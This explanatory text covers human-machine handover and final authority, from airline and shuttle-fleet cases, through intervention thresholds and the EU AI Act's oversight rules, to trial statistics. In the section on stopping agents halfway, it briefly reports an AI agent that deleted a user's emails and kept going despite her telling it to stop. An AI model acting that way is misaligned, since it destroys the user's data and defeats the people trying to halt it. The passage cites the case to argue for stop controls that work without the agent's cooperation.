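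On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, describes what happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with two copilots in the cockpit and the captain resting, when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

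| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | The other says they have lost the speeds, then notes the change in flight control law |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand airspeed display is correct again, after 29 seconds |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The warning stops soon afterwards |
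| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

A *flight control law* is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In the A330's normal law, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Without reliable airspeeds, the computers changed to an alternate law that lacked this protection. The copilot kept raising the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. To recover, he would have had to lower the nose and keep it down.

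The copilot announced almost at once that he had the controls, which was a fast takeover by the measure used in the driving experiments. The alarm had worked, but the third step of the handover had failed. The crew got no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. Messages about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, appeared on the screen in quick succession. One gave a maximum speed and none gave a minimum, which may have led the crew to fear flying too fast.

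The stall warning made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot seems to have responded by raising the nose, which stopped the warning again.

BEA doesn't attribute all of this to one crew's poor performance. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also doubted the stall warning, and none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Those incidents hadn't led to a serious departure from the flight path, so the airline, Airbus and the regulators had considered the risk under control, even though a handover that usually ends well can occasionally end very badly.

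The two copilots had also received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. In the simulator they had practised stalls at low altitude, where they expected the warning and already knew how to respond.

### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* means misjudging which mode the automation is in, or what that mode does. The person may then do something that would be right in another mode.

On Air France 447, the copilot may not have realised that the flight controls' switch to alternate law had removed the protection against stalling. If he believed that the aircraft couldn't stall, he had reason to think the stall warning was false. His colleague had read out the change of law, but the recordings can't show how either of them understood it.

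The second concerns the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft. Before the failure, the bars showed how to hold the cruising altitude. They disappeared, then returned by themselves in a different mode and soon indicated a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. BEA thinks the copilot may have followed them, believing they would keep him at cruising level. A small label showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out.

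Mode confusion can also start with a setting a pilot enters. Slides by SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case, in which the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as the crew intended.

Designers can reduce the danger with fewer modes and by displaying what the automation is about to do, since "climbing at 1,400 feet per minute" is harder to misread than an abbreviation. An aid that has switched itself off should stay off until someone switches it back on. The BEA questions whether the flight director should have come back without any action by the crew. In the shuttle fleet, the same rule would stop lane-keeping from returning unannounced while an operator is steering around a van.

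### Stop first, ask afterwards

A shuttle has an option that the A330 lacked. At 10 metres per second, an operator who needs 8 seconds to take over uses up 80 metres. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops in

10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres

and takes 5 seconds to do it. If it keeps going until the operator takes over and brakes, it travels 80 + 25 = 105 metres. The shuttle should therefore stop first and request help afterwards. The operator then has a stationary vehicle to deal with, and a slow response causes a delay instead of a collision.

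The 8 seconds also depend on an operator being free. With the average wait of 40 seconds calculated earlier for a normal day, a shuttle that kept driving would travel 400 metres before anyone looked at it.

Stopping for every doubt would be a nuisance, so the shuttle can wait a little if it sees the problem early. The longest it can wait is

(distance to the problem − stopping distance) / speed

For a barrier 60 metres ahead, that gives (60 − 25) / 10 = 3.5 seconds. The operators' median answer time is 4 seconds, so most answers would come too late. The shuttle can still request an answer during those 3.5 seconds, provided it starts braking when they run out.

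### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping isn't always safe, because a shuttle that stops on a level crossing may be in the path of a train. Suppose the crossing is 12 metres wide and the shuttle is 6 metres long, with a full speed of 10 metres per second. Once the shuttle is less than 25 metres from the crossing at full speed, it can't stop in time and has to travel up to 25 + 12 + 6 = 43 metres to get clear. That takes 4.3 seconds, which is too short for the operator who needs 8 seconds.

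The shuttle should therefore approach a level crossing only if there is room for it on the far side and its sensors and steering are working. It needs enough backup equipment to finish crossing after any single failure. The company could also route the shuttles away from level crossings. Tunnels and fire station exits need similar rules. A stop that is harmless for one shuttle can block a street when many stop together, as Waymo's taxis did.

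An aircraft in flight can't stop, and Bainbridge uses it as her example of a process that someone or something has to keep stable. The nearest equivalent of a safe stop is steady flight. On Air France 447, only the airspeed readings had failed, so in principle a simpler automatic mode could have kept the wings level and held the nose angle and thrust while the crew worked out what was wrong. That mode would have needed careful testing, because turbulence tilted the aircraft by 8 degrees within two seconds of the autopilot disconnecting.

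### Rules that set a time budget

Bainbridge bases her advice on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it. Otherwise, people can shut the process down by hand if it can run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within a few seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process.

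For failures in between, thoroughly practised responses can give operators more time. Operators need to rehearse these responses often on a realistic simulator. If a failure requires more actions than a person can complete in time, the automation has to do some of them.

When nuclear designers analyse an accident, they do not rely on operators to act during a fixed initial period, so the automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe alone. This period is often thirty minutes, though it varies between countries and types of accident. Operators may act sooner if they understand the situation, but designers cannot depend on them to do so.

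UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems in cars, allows far less time. The car has to request a takeover early enough for the driver to take over, and make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins slowing to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, though it may begin at once after a severe failure. The UN has since worked on broader rules for automated driving, so designers have to check which regulation applies to each vehicle.

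The gap between 10 seconds and 30 minutes exists partly because a driver looks at one road, whereas reactor operators may have to find one fault behind hundreds of alarms. The nuclear rule is also based on the assumption that nobody helps during the period, while the UN rule gives the driver a chance to help and has the car act if they don't. On the illustrative curve for the shuttle operators, about 3% would miss a 10-second limit. That would be far too many if the car simply stopped steering, but it may be acceptable if the car can stop itself somewhere reasonably safe, which often rules out a live motorway lane.

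For the shuttle fleet, the company could combine the two. Its safety analysis would not rely on an operator to act until a shuttle had stopped and then waited as long as the longest wait for an operator on a bad day. Every place where a shuttle might stop would have to be safe for that long, so a bus lane might be acceptable but a junction would not.

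## Who has the last word when they disagree

An operator and a machine can still disagree after a handover. For example, an operator who has taken over a shuttle may steer toward a gap where the pedestrian detector reports a child. *Final authority* is the power to prevail in such a disagreement. The designer has to assign it beforehand because there is no time to settle the matter when the disagreement occurs.

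It makes little sense to give one party the last word on everything a vehicle does. For each action, the designer asks who can act in time, who has the better information and how much harm would follow if the wrong party prevailed. If waiting is safe, both can have a veto. Here is a possible assignment for the shuttle fleet:

| Action | Who prevails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brake for a person ahead | Shuttle | An operator can't respond within a second |
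| Stop when the operator orders it | Operator, but the shuttle first clears a level crossing | A needless stop usually does little harm |
| Move off after a stop | Either can veto | Waiting is safe |
| Cross a solid line to pass a van | Either can veto | The operator judges the situation, and the shuttle checks for oncoming traffic |
| Close a street | Operator | There is time, and the operator may know something the agent doesn't |

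Two vetoes can leave a shuttle stuck, for example if the detector mistakes a plastic bag for a person. The operator then needs a limited way to override the detector, such as ordering the shuttle past at walking pace after checking a second camera.

### When a machine should act unasked

Suppose a machine detects a hazard and the person won't act in time. A right intervention prevents a loss *L*, and a wrong one costs *C*. If *w* is the chance that the machine is wrong, the expected gain from intervening is

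(1 − *w*)*L* − *wC*

This is positive, and the machine should intervene, when

*w* < *L* / (*L* + *C*)

| Cost of a wrong intervention | Intervene if the chance of being wrong is below |
|---|---|
| *C* = *L*/4 | 0.8 |
| *C* = *L* | 0.5 |
| *C* = 4*L* | 0.2 |

When a wrong intervention does little harm, the machine can be wrong most of the time and still do more good than harm. *L* and *C* have to be in the same unit, so someone has to decide, for example, how many bruises are as bad as a broken leg. *C* should also include the long-term harm that results if people lose trust in the system and switch it off.

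*Human versus automation in responding to failures* applies the same reasoning to the broader question of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation requires the person's and the machine's rates of misses and false alarms, the harm or benefit of each outcome, and how common failures are.

The simple rule assumes that the person won't act. If the person would deal with a real hazard in a share *h* of cases, the machine's intervention prevents a loss only in the rest, and the limit becomes

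(1 − *h*)*L* / ((1 − *h*)*L* + *C*)

With *C* = *L* and *h* = 0.75, the limit drops from 0.5 to 0.2. A machine should therefore hold back while the person is still likely to act. TRL's *Bus Safety Standard Advanced Emergency Braking AEB* describes bus systems that do this. They typically warn the driver first and brake only if the driver doesn't react, which is much later than a driver would normally brake.

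### Braking with standing passengers

Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor. TRL's *Bus Safety Standard AEB* estimates that automatic braking on city buses could prevent up to about 25% of pedestrian deaths, and finds that the added risk to passengers comes almost entirely from false alarms. One likely reason is that a driver about to hit someone brakes hard anyway, but too late, so passengers can fall either way.

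On that assumption, *L* is the harm to the pedestrian and *C* is the harm to the passengers. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard stop does an average of one unit of harm to each standing passenger, and that hitting a pedestrian does 4 units at low speed and 40 at full speed.

| Standing passengers | Limit on *w* at low speed | Limit on *w* at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
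| 16 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A crowded shuttle moving slowly should therefore brake hard only if its confidence is at least 80%, while at full speed 29% is enough. The shuttle can start braking gently at lower confidence, because gentle braking knocks over fewer people.

Regulators have found this trade-off difficult. An older UN regulation on emergency braking, published on EUR-Lex, called the benefit "rather uncertain" for vehicles such as buses with standing passengers, because they mostly don't run in highway conditions. *Bus Braking Data Analysis*, written for Transport for London (TfL), compares several options for a braking standard. Some combinations would preserve a strong response to real hazards but slightly increase the risk to people on board. The analysis warns that adopting certain other options alone could bring cheap but ineffective systems onto the market.

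### A narrow trigger in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on some fighter aircraft can take control from the pilot for a few seconds. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system prompts the pilot when a crash is likely. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and begins a 5-g climb.

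Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the requirements for the automatic ground collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing needless warnings above recovering the aircraft.

The break-even rule helps explain why the system's whole purpose comes last. Fighter pilots fly low and close together on purpose, so a needless climb could itself cause a collision, and a conscious pilot nearly always pulls up in time. With *C* = *L*/4 and a pilot who would act in 99% of cases, the machine should intervene only if its chance of being wrong is below 4%. At the last moment, a pilot who still hasn't pulled up is probably unconscious or disoriented, and the limit rises to 80%. The best time to intervene is therefore the latest moment at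 which the aircraft can still climb clear.

*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a video of one such rescue. *Auto GCAS*, by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots, while *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, by the Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL), counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. These totals are evidence that the system saves lives, but they leave out needless activations, so they don't measure how well its designers kept it from interfering.

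### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works independently of air traffic control. When two aircraft get too close, it advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs what happened.

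A controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations. Technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode, in which his screen showed no collision warnings. He noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the same crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

The Boeing descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

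The controller decided late, but BFU found that his instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. He couldn't know about the TCAS advisory until a crew told him. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the advisory, while another aircraft was calling him, and he missed their report.

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule that a TCAS advisory overrode the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so is too dangerous, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Pilots don't have enough time after an advisory to consult anyone. BFU also wanted aircraft to send their advisories to controllers automatically.

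The break-even rule can't settle a case like this for one aircraft alone, because the right action for the Tupolev depended on what the Boeing did. Both crews had to follow the same source of advice, and only TCAS coordinated its advice to both. The same problem could arise if two shuttles met head-on in a narrow street. If their software has assigned one to reverse, an operator who orders the other one back may make both reverse.

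According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a site for pilots, international rules now give TCAS priority over the controller. Crews don't always follow this rule. A forum post by Squawk7777 (2013) reproduces a summary of a Swiss investigation into a 2011 near-collision in which one crew followed TCAS at first, then went back to following the controller. The two aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other.

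### Repeated action on one bad sensor

In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Five months later, a similar malfunction brought down another 737 MAX in Ethiopia and killed all 157 on board, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*.

In both aircraft, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle properly when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) says the official report on the first crash lists nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor to measure that angle. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) says the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was a replacement that nobody had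 calibrated properly.

The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS then pushed it down again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that Boeing's assumptions turned out to be incorrect when MCAS activated repeatedly.

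Once such a sensor has failed, the next activation is wrong for the same reason as the last. A pilot's resistance is evidence that the push isn't needed, and repeating the push does nothing to offset that evidence. An engineer could easily overlook this and conclude that the intervention passes the break-even test, because the chance that the sensor is wrong is small when averaged over all flights.

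Suppose a machine's first push has a 20% chance of being wrong. Pilots resist 95% of wrong pushes and 10% of right ones. When a pilot resists, the chance that the push was wrong rises to

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.70

If *C* = *L*, the first push was justified but a second one isn't. The numbers are invented, but a machine that ignores a person's resistance discards useful information. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors and normally pushes the nose down only once per event.

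### Hard and soft flight limits

Airbus and Boeing have long differed over whether a pilot should be able to push an aircraft past its limits. On modern Airbus aircraft, the flight computers normally enforce *hard limits*. However far the pilot moves the stick, the computers keep the load on the aircraft to about 2.5 g, the bank to 67 degrees and the wings below the angle at which they stall. On the Boeing 777 and 787, the limits are *soft*. The controls get heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can go beyond it.

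The case for hard limits is that people overreact when startled. With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly the steepest safe climb, without having to judge how much the aircraft can take.

The case for soft limits is that engineers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet, and its crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, twice what a hard limit would have allowed. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. A defender of hard limits could reply that a limit on bank angle might have prevented the fall.

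Hard limits also depend on sensors. In 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air froze in similar positions on a Lufthansa Airbus A321. The computers rejected the third, which was right, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

Accident rates can't settle the argument, because serious accidents are rare and the two makers' aircraft differ in much more than their limits. A hard limit seems reasonable when the sensors are reliable and engineers know the boundary better than a pilot could judge it. If the sensors disagree, the computers should drop the limit and clearly alert the crew that it is gone, to avoid the kind of mode confusion that may have occurred on Air France 447.

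The 737 MAX doesn't fit the usual contrast. Boeing normally gives the pilot the last word, and a pilot could switch MCAS off, but in practice the two crews couldn't use that authority.

### An override that people can use

An override is usable only if the person can see the need for it, has time to act, knows how to use it, and can stop the machine without creating a new danger. If each condition held in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66% (0.9⁴).

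| Condition | In the 737 MAX crashes | For the shuttles' routing agent |
|---|---|---|
| See the need | Several alerts at once hid the cause | A map shows each change before and after the agent makes it |
| Have time | MCAS could act again about five seconds after the pilots adjusted the tail | The agent changes one street at a time and then pauses |
| Know the means | Pilots had inadequate documentation | One stop button, which operators practise using |
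| Stop safely | Switching off the electric motor left pilots a hand wheel that was hard to turn at speed | The software completes or undoes the current change |

The entries on alerts and documentation are based on AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*. The last condition mattered in Ethiopia. The crew switched off the motor that MCAS used, but the tail was already badly out of position and the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

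### Stopping an agent halfway

Stopping is a particular problem with AI agents because many tasks are safe before they start and after they finish, but not in between. Suppose the routing agent is reversing the direction of travel in a narrow street. It sends the new route to one shuttle every 3 seconds, so updating all 40 takes two minutes. An operator spots a mistake after one minute and presses stop. Twenty shuttles now have the new route and twenty still have the old one, so they may meet head-on.

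The designer could have the agent prepare all 40 changes and then switch every shuttle at the same moment. Nothing has changed if the operator stops the agent before the switch, and the shuttles are at least consistent with one another if the operator stops it afterwards. Database programmers call such an all-or-nothing change a *transaction*. Where a transaction is impossible, the software should record each step and how to reverse it, and the shuttles should wait somewhere safe until it finishes.

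Some steps can't be reversed, such as messaging every passenger or paying a supplier. The agent should leave these until last and ask for approval before taking them.

The stop button also has to work without the agent's cooperation. The agent that deleted a user's emails carried on despite her messages telling it to stop. A better control blocks new actions, lets the current small step finish or undoes it, and then removes the agent's access to other systems. If the agent has started scheduled jobs or other agents, the control must stop those too, or they will continue the task.

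### What the law requires

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

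These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

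Little of this may apply directly to the shuttle company, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law. The routing agent might count as high-risk if it were a safety component in managing road traffic. But under the 2026 regulation, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes AI meant only to make a service more efficient.

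Article 14 largely overlaps with the four conditions for an override, but it can't give people abilities they lack. Ben Green makes this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies and argues that people can't do what most of them require. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to open both to public review.

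The evidence on supervision mostly supports Green. Doctors in the heart-sound trial often followed wrong advice, and few of the people testing Anthropic's coding agent refused a dangerous command. But those results come from particular arrangements, and people do better when they get feedback or know something the machine doesn't. Article 14 also requires "effective" oversight. The law could require much of the evidence Green wants if regulators take that word to mean measured performance, but his objection still applies if they accept a job description and a stop button as enough.

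### Who takes the blame

A person who formally has the last word is also easy to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator in a *moral crumple zone* protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

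The crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, but Uber made the decisions about staffing and braking.

Blame sometimes extends beyond the operator closest to the accident. BFU found that managers had for years tolerated a single controller working through the night, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's company of negligent homicide. A man who had lost his family in the collision had already killed the controller in 2004.

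There is still a good case for leaving some decisions to a person, even one less accurate than the machine. A judge who jails a defendant can hear the defendant, give reasons and answer for the decision on appeal. A model can't lose its job or be ashamed of what it did. Many such decisions, including bail, also require choosing between aims, and people may reasonably want to leave that choice to someone they can hold responsible.

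Accountability of this kind can make decisions less accurate, and an organisation can often measure by how much. In the earlier example of the van classifier, giving operators the last word lowered accuracy from 90% to 88.5%, which is 15 extra errors in 1,000 cases. Those errors would not be justified when classifying vans, where nobody needs a hearing, but they could be when deciding whether to refuse someone a home.

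Merely putting a person at the end of the process doesn't ensure accountability. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) questions the assumption, common in American policy, that a person's review of the output is enough to preserve accountability. A loan officer with 30 seconds per file can sign a refusal but can't explain it. If the officer is to answer for the decision, the bank has to provide enough time and information to reach a different decision from the model's, and must not punish officers for doing so.

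The people who chose the settings should be responsible for decisions too fast for an operator to make, such as emergency braking. The company can name the manager who approved the values of *L* and *C*, and keep a record of the evidence that manager had.

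## Testing the combined system and watching it in use

The manager who approves the shuttles' braking settings needs evidence that the vehicles, the software and the operators work well together. Designers can get some of this evidence from a diagram before they build anything, but the rest has to come from trials and records of the system in service.

### Tracing each exchange

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose a five-step way to find, on paper, failures between person and machine. The analyst first draws the person's and the machine's activities in separate lanes, then marks every arrow that crosses between lanes, because each crossing is an exchange that can fail. Third, the analyst checks each exchange against a general list of failures, and fourth, restates the relevant ones for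 the particular system. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Part of the general list concerns the machine's output. The last column applies it to the path a shuttle suggests for passing a van.

| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | The path runs too close to the van |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Most bad paths are on streets with parked bicycles |
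| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Two shuttles suggest different paths past the same van |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | The path jumps from left to right as a shadow moves |
| Uncertainty | Does the output show how confident the machine is? | A guess looks the same on the screen as a near-certainty |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually in unusual conditions? | The path leads through floodwater |

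The other part is checking whether people use the output as the designer intended. They may misuse it, abuse it on purpose or stop using it.

Larwood and colleagues work through an example in which an imaginary AI suggests to an air traffic controller where to fit an extra aircraft into the landing order. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the controller and the AI each work out an order, and the controller chooses between them.

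If the controller can't understand the AI's suggestions in time, they may start ignoring them or accept them without understanding them. Possible causes are data at the edge of what the AI can handle, or a suggested order that changes with every small change in the data. Larwood and colleagues suggest training the controller, adding a safety margin around the AI's expected conditions, and monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance. They would also like the AI to warn the controller when it reaches the edge of those conditions, but admit that the edge can be hard to detect.

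Some failures are easy to fix at this stage. Suppose a shuttle suggests passing on the left whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that left is the better side. If the estimate wavers between 48% and 52%, the suggestion keeps changing while the operator reads it. The shuttle can avoid this by switching its suggestion only when the chance that the other side is better reaches 60%. Engineers call this gap between switching points *hysteresis*, and the thermostat's two switching temperatures are another example.

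Larwood and colleagues don't measure how many real failures the method finds. The method also depends on someone thinking of each failure, so the company still needs trials.

### Three arms on the same tasks

A trial of the combined system needs three arms: the person alone, the machine alone and both together. Without the first two, it can't show whether the person or the machine adds anything. All three arms use the same tasks and scoring. Because operators may remember a scene, the organiser divides the scenes into sets and rotates the sets so that each one appears in every arm but no operator sees a scene twice.

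Suppose the shuttle company uses 600 recorded scenes of a stopped van, 60 of which contain a hazard that makes passing unsafe. The results are illustrative.

| Arm | Hazards caught, out of 60 | Safe passes refused, out of 540 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 48 | 27 |
| Machine alone | 51 | 54 |
| Both together | 54 | 30 |

The middle row shows what the operators add to the machine. Without it, the company would learn only that the machine helps the operators. The operators cut needless refusals from 54 to 30, which is unlikely to be luck. Their effect on safety is less clear. They caught 5 of the 9 hazards that the machine missed, but let through 2 of the 51 that it caught. If they made no real difference to safety, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 45% of the time. Nor can the company assume that adding operators improves safety, since pairs in published studies have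 often done worse than the better party alone.

Recorded scenes are also easier than a night shift. A later trial should use the people who will do the job, rather than the engineers who built the system, and last a full shift. Some failures should come late in the shift, because the people testing Anthropic's coding agent caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. The trial should include failures that trigger an alarm and failures that don't, since a detector that misses a pedestrian gives no warning.

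Failures should also be about as rare in the test as in service, but then it can take a long time to collect enough of them to measure how often operators catch them. If an operator handles 100 requests per shift and 1 in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, collecting 60 errors takes 600 shifts. Planting an error in 1 request in 50 reduces that to 30 shifts but makes operators more alert. The company can plant errors at two rates, such as 1 in 20 and 1 in 100. If operators catch a clearly smaller share at the lower rate, they will probably catch an even smaller share in service.

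### What 60 planted errors can show

Suppose the company plants 60 errors and operators catch 45. The catch rate is 45 / 60 = 75%, but another 60 errors would probably give a different figure. A standard 95% interval for a rate *p* measured in *n* trials, called the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, this is (0.782 ± 0.114) / 1.064, or about 63% to 84%. If the company had required a catch rate of 80%, the trial would not show whether that requirement was met. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side takes roughly 290 errors.

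The formula assumes that the 60 results are independent. If 15 operators see four errors each, a careless operator may miss all four. If the correlation between one operator's results is 0.2, then by the earlier formula for judges with correlated errors, each set of four is equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 2.5 independent results. The 60 results then count as 37.5, and the interval widens to about 59% to 86%.

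### Thirty thousand clean trials

A trial with no failures doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a shuttle hits something in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes around a van, the company needs 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 passes without a collision. If the shuttle collides once, the company needs about 47,000 passes in total. At 40 passes an hour for 16 hours a day, 30,000 passes take 47 days.

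Those passes aren't really independent, though, because all 40 shuttles run the same software in the same weather. If the danger comes from a condition that affects the whole fleet for a day, such as freezing fog, the company's sample is 47 days, and the bound is 3/47, or about 6% of days. The company could still face as many as 23 such days a year, even after 30,000 passes without an incident. It would learn more about those days from tests in fog, in snow and with the traffic lights out than from another 30,000 passes in fine weather.

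The calculation assumes that the failure rate stays the same, but a software update can change it. If the company updates the shuttles every two weeks, each version completes about 9,000 passes, which is enough to show only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 3,000. If an update changed only the passenger display, earlier passes are still some evidence about the new version, but how much weight to give them is a matter of judgement. The company can replay every recorded hazard through the new version, then run it on two shuttles before installing it on the other 38.

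Even an update meant to fix a fault needs its own test. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether a 2025 update had stopped Waymo's taxis from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the update. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of violations per bus encountered, because police may not see every violation and most schools close for the summer.

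### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Driverless taxis now provide the largest public record of highly automated vehicles in ordinary traffic. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

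The comparison needs mileage, or *exposure*, because a fleet that drives more will have more crashes. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, while other companies publish little or none, so the result covers only Waymo. Both rates also have to count the same thing, either crashes or vehicles in crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo points out that comparing its cars' crashes per mile with a whole city's crashes per mile would therefore make its fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

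*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. The share of crashes that involved turning across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. However, the mix can't show whether the total number of crashes rose or fell. If turning crashes fell from 10 to 5 and all others from 90 to 9, the share of turning crashes would rise from 10% to 36% even though the roads had become much safer.

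*Reporting* differs even more than mileage. During the study period, companies had to report any physical contact with a driverless car, while people leave many minor crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that a reasonable person would not have called in 308 of the 372 reported cases involving Waymo cars without a driver. If the study had counted all 372, Waymo's crash rate would have appeared about 80% higher than the human rate instead of 68% lower.

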